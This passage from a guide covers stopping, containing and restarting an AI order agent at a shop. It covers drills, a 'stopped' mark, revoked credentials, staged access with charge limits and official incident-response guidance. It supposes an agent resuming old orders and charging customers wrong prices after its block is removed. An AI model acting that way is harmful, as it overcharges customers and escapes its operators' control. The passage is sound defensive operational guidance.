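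The drills can also easily fail to be independent. If the shop doesn't empty the queues between drills, one drill can affect the next. If the program standing in for the courier firm accepts every cancellation, while the real firm refuses those after 17:30, all 60 drills contain the same mistake. The calculation still counts them as 60 separate pieces of evidence, although none of them tests what happens when the courier firm refuses a late cancellation.

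When the agent changes, earlier drill results apply only to the old version, so strictly the count restarts at zero. This is a good reason to automate the drills. If each one takes 15 minutes and needs nobody present, the shop can run 60 in 15 hours.

### When the power comes back

Restarting an agent carries a hazard that woodworkers know from power cuts. If a power cut stops a saw while its switch is on, the saw will start again when the power returns, even if somebody is clearing wood from the blade. Restoring the power is harmless in itself, but whoever does it may be in another building and not know that anyone is near the saw.

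Large electric motors commonly have a no-volt release to keep them from restarting on their own after a power failure. The release opens the circuit when the power fails, and the circuit stays open after the power returns until somebody resets the release.

Without an equivalent, the order agent behaves like the saw. The shop disconnects it on Friday because of wrong prices. On Monday, a network technician finds a blocking rule with no explanation and removes it, thinking the task is to repair a connection. The harness reconnects, resumes its old orders and begins to charge customers.

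The shop should make restoring the connection and restarting the agent separate steps. It can store a "stopped" mark outside the harness and allow only one or two named people to remove it. The harness has to check for the mark before it does any work, and if it can't check, it doesn't start. Because a faulty harness might ignore the mark, the shop should also keep the agent's credentials revoked until those people decide to restart the agent.

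### Conditions for a restart

The most detailed official guidance is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026. Its ten practices are voluntary and mainly intended for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though they may also apply to companies that use such agents. The seventh practice is to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume. Restarting the order agent should depend on five conditions.

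**The shop understands the cause.** "The agent used wrong prices" describes the fault but doesn't explain it. The price file may have been out of date, or the model may have read the wrong column, and a new file fixes only the first problem. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies recommend checking that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. Replaying it through the model may not work, because AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce, as ExecutiveGov's workshop report *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* notes. The shop can instead test whether a copy of its controls blocks the recorded charge requests. If the shop never finds the cause, it should let the agent prepare charges but not make them without approval.

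**Unknown outcomes are settled or on hold.** The payment company may take weeks to investigate the sixth charge. The other orders needn't wait for it, as long as the shop keeps the affected order blocked.

**The receiving systems still refuse the old credentials.** After the restarted agent gets new credentials, the shop uses the old ones to try a one-cent charge to its own card, which the payment company should refuse. The shop should run this test after every repair or restored backup, since either can bring an old key back into use. If a provider can't supply evidence and the verdict on it is still "indeterminate", the agent should restart without access to that provider.

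**Someone has reviewed the queued work.** The 40 orders are cancelled, so the shop should remove their remaining messages, retries and timers. For other orders that arrived during the stop, it should create new tasks with current prices instead of releasing the old ones. Lu would also require a review of any saved state the agent will reuse. A note in the agent's memory such as "order 31: charge failed, try again" can cause a new charge even when every queue is empty.

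**Access returns in stages.** The shop might use these:

| Stage | What the agent can do | Most it can charge in a day without approval | When the next stage begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | look up prices and propose charges | nothing | its proposals for last week's orders are all correct |
| 2 | charge customers after a person approves each charge | nothing | 299 proposed charges in a row need no correction |
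| 3 | make up to 50 charges of at most 80 euros a day | 4,000 euros | two weeks pass without a wrong charge |
| 4 | work as before | the account's usual limit | – |

The number of charges in the second stage, 299, comes from the same calculation as the number of drills. It supports 95% confidence that at most 1% of charges are wrong, as long as later orders resemble those 299 and the errors are independent. The payment company or a separate program should enforce the limits in the third stage, since the harness could ignore them.

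The shop also has to retest its safeguards before it gives the agent a working payment key. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists monitors, logging, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms among the things operators should validate before a restart. Staff may have changed firewall rules or switched off an alarm during the incident, so a drill from the previous month doesn't prove that the safeguards still work. The agencies also want senior leaders to be satisfied with the risk before work resumes, and National Law Review adds that the operator should write down the decision and the risk it has accepted.

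A backlog can create considerable pressure to restart early. If the agent normally handles 300 orders a day and staff can manage 100, 600 orders are waiting after three days. Eurasia Review recommends practising essential work without the AI, so that people never become too dependent on it to withdraw its authority. The shop's drills could include an afternoon of processing orders by hand. If staff can manage only 100 orders a day, the shop can arrange temporary help in advance or close part of the website during a stop. Both are cheaper than restarting an agent that still has the wrong prices.
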